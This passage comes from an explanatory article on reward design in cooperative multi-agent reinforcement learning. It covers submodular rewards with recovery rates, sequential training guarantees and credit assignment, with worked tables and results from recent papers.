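The effort budget explains the difference between the last two rows. A robot that visits all three stations exceeds the theory's budget of 1, as does a chaser that catches both escapees in tag. A deadline of 10 to 19 steps restores the budget because each robot can then visit only one station, so the one-step calculation applies again. Discounting adds milder time pressure. If the team earns 1 on completing its visits, and rewards lose 1% of their value per step, completion is worth 0.90 to the specialists and 0.74 to the group.

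In Bettini and colleagues' Dispersion experiments, uniform agents earned less because they were slower to collect food that they could still reach. This is weaker evidence for specialised roles than a failure under a reward that needs agents in several places at once.

### When a repeat visit is worth less

Many monitoring jobs lie between these two cases. A gauge reading from a minute ago still has some value, so a new one adds less than the first did. Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*, study rewards of this kind, in which a visit never adds more when the team has made more other visits. Their example is a fleet of drones that monitors road traffic. A road has its full value w before the first visit, drops to zero when a drone observes it, and then recovers. A visit ℓ steps after the previous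 one earns

w·(1 − exp(−βℓ))

where β is the recovery rate. If β is zero, only the first visit to each road ever pays, as in a whole-episode reward. If β is very large, each road recovers fully by the next step, and the reward is a sum over roads of a max over drones at every step, which is (mean, max) up to a constant factor.

The recovery rate therefore controls how much roles are worth. Suppose each of the three stations has a full value of 1 and a robot can move between any two in one step. Three specialists stay where they are and earn 3·(1 − exp(−β)) per step in the long run. A group does best by circling the stations, visiting each one every three steps, and earns 1 − exp(−3β) per step.

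| Recovery rate β | Specialists, per step | Group, per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 1.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 1.00 | 2.60 |
| Full recovery at every step | 3 | 1 | 3 |

When recovery is slow, a group that keeps moving does almost as well as specialists, but it needs a way to track where it has been. A policy that depends only on the robots' current positions may not be enough, and in general the best policy can depend on every agent's history.

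The method of Zolfimoselo and colleagues gives each agent a memory of its own last m positions and trains the agents one after another. The first learns to earn as much as it can alone. The second is paid for what it adds to the first agent's visits, and so on. In the traffic example, the largest fraction by which visits more than m steps old can reduce the value of a new visit is c = exp(−β(m + 1)). Apart from estimation error, the resulting team earns at least

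(1 − c)/(2 − c)

of the best possible return. At β = 0.4, this guarantee is 25% with no memory and 44% with a memory of three steps. At β = 0, where only first visits count, it is zero unless the memory covers the whole episode.

With full recovery, the guarantee is one half. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had already proved the same guarantee for rewards that depend only on the current step. A small example shows why it can't be higher. Robot 1 can reach stations A and B, but robot 2 can reach only A. If robot 1 trains first and happens to choose A, robot 2 can't increase the team's coverage, so the team covers one station instead of two.

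Zolfimoselo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid of roads with up to 30 drones. Longer memory helped most when recovery was slow. Their method earned about as much reward as a policy-gradient method given the same computing time with up to six drones, and more with ten or more. With 20 times the computing time, the policy-gradient method earned up to 6% more than theirs with up to 15 drones, but still less with 30.

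These results require that the designer knows how the drones move and that no drone's movement affects another's, so they don't apply to robots that can block each other in a corridor. They also don't cover an outer min. Under the all-or-nothing reward for three gauges, the first two readings add nothing and the third adds 1, so the last visit is worth more than the earlier ones. A designer who wants the guarantee has to reward each gauge separately.

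### Who gets the credit

When agents train one after another, each receives only what it adds to the team's reward, rather than the full team reward. These individual rewards sum to the team's total. This works well with an inner max, because a second robot at the same gauge receives nothing and has a reason to go elsewhere. It fails with an inner min, because an agent can receive nothing for a contribution the team needs. If lifting a machine takes three robots, the third to arrive receives the whole reward and the first two receive nothing, so a robot that trains first, alone, never learns to go there.

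Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, found a similar failure when two agents learned at the same time. They used a divided Overcooked kitchen like the one described earlier, with the ingredients on one side of a counter and the pots on the other. The agents earned a reward for delivering soup and small bonuses for useful intermediate steps.

The test changed only who received the bonus for putting an ingredient in the pot:

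| | Bonus to the cook | Bonus to the supplier | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credit | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Acting chef only | 6 | 0 | 6 |

When only the acting chef was rewarded, the supplier largely stopped supplying. Useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode, and the return fell by 67.7, to 0.4 (one correct soup is worth 20). The return dropped in all five training runs. The same happened with a hand-written reward, where the return was 65.6 when the chefs shared the bonuses and 0.4 when they didn't.

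The result applies only to algorithms that keep a separate reward for each agent. An algorithm that trains every agent on the team total can't distinguish the two rows of the table. It has the opposite weakness that an agent can earn the full reward while its partner does the work, as happened with the idle cook trained by Mao and Perrault.

Bonuses for intermediate steps should also have the same structure as the task. In Urgun and Gungor's version of level-based foraging, two agents had to load every food item together. The hand-written bonus rewarded each agent for approaching the item nearest to itself, even when this took the pair further from any item they could reach together. A better measure of progress finds the farther agent's distance to each item, then takes the smallest of these distances. In terms of closeness, this is a max over items of a min over agents, the same (max, min)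 structure as meeting at one item. A language model with access to this measure wrote a reward function that gave a larger reward for such progress, and the average return rose from 0.66 to 0.88 out of 1. The hand-written reward's results varied widely between runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.
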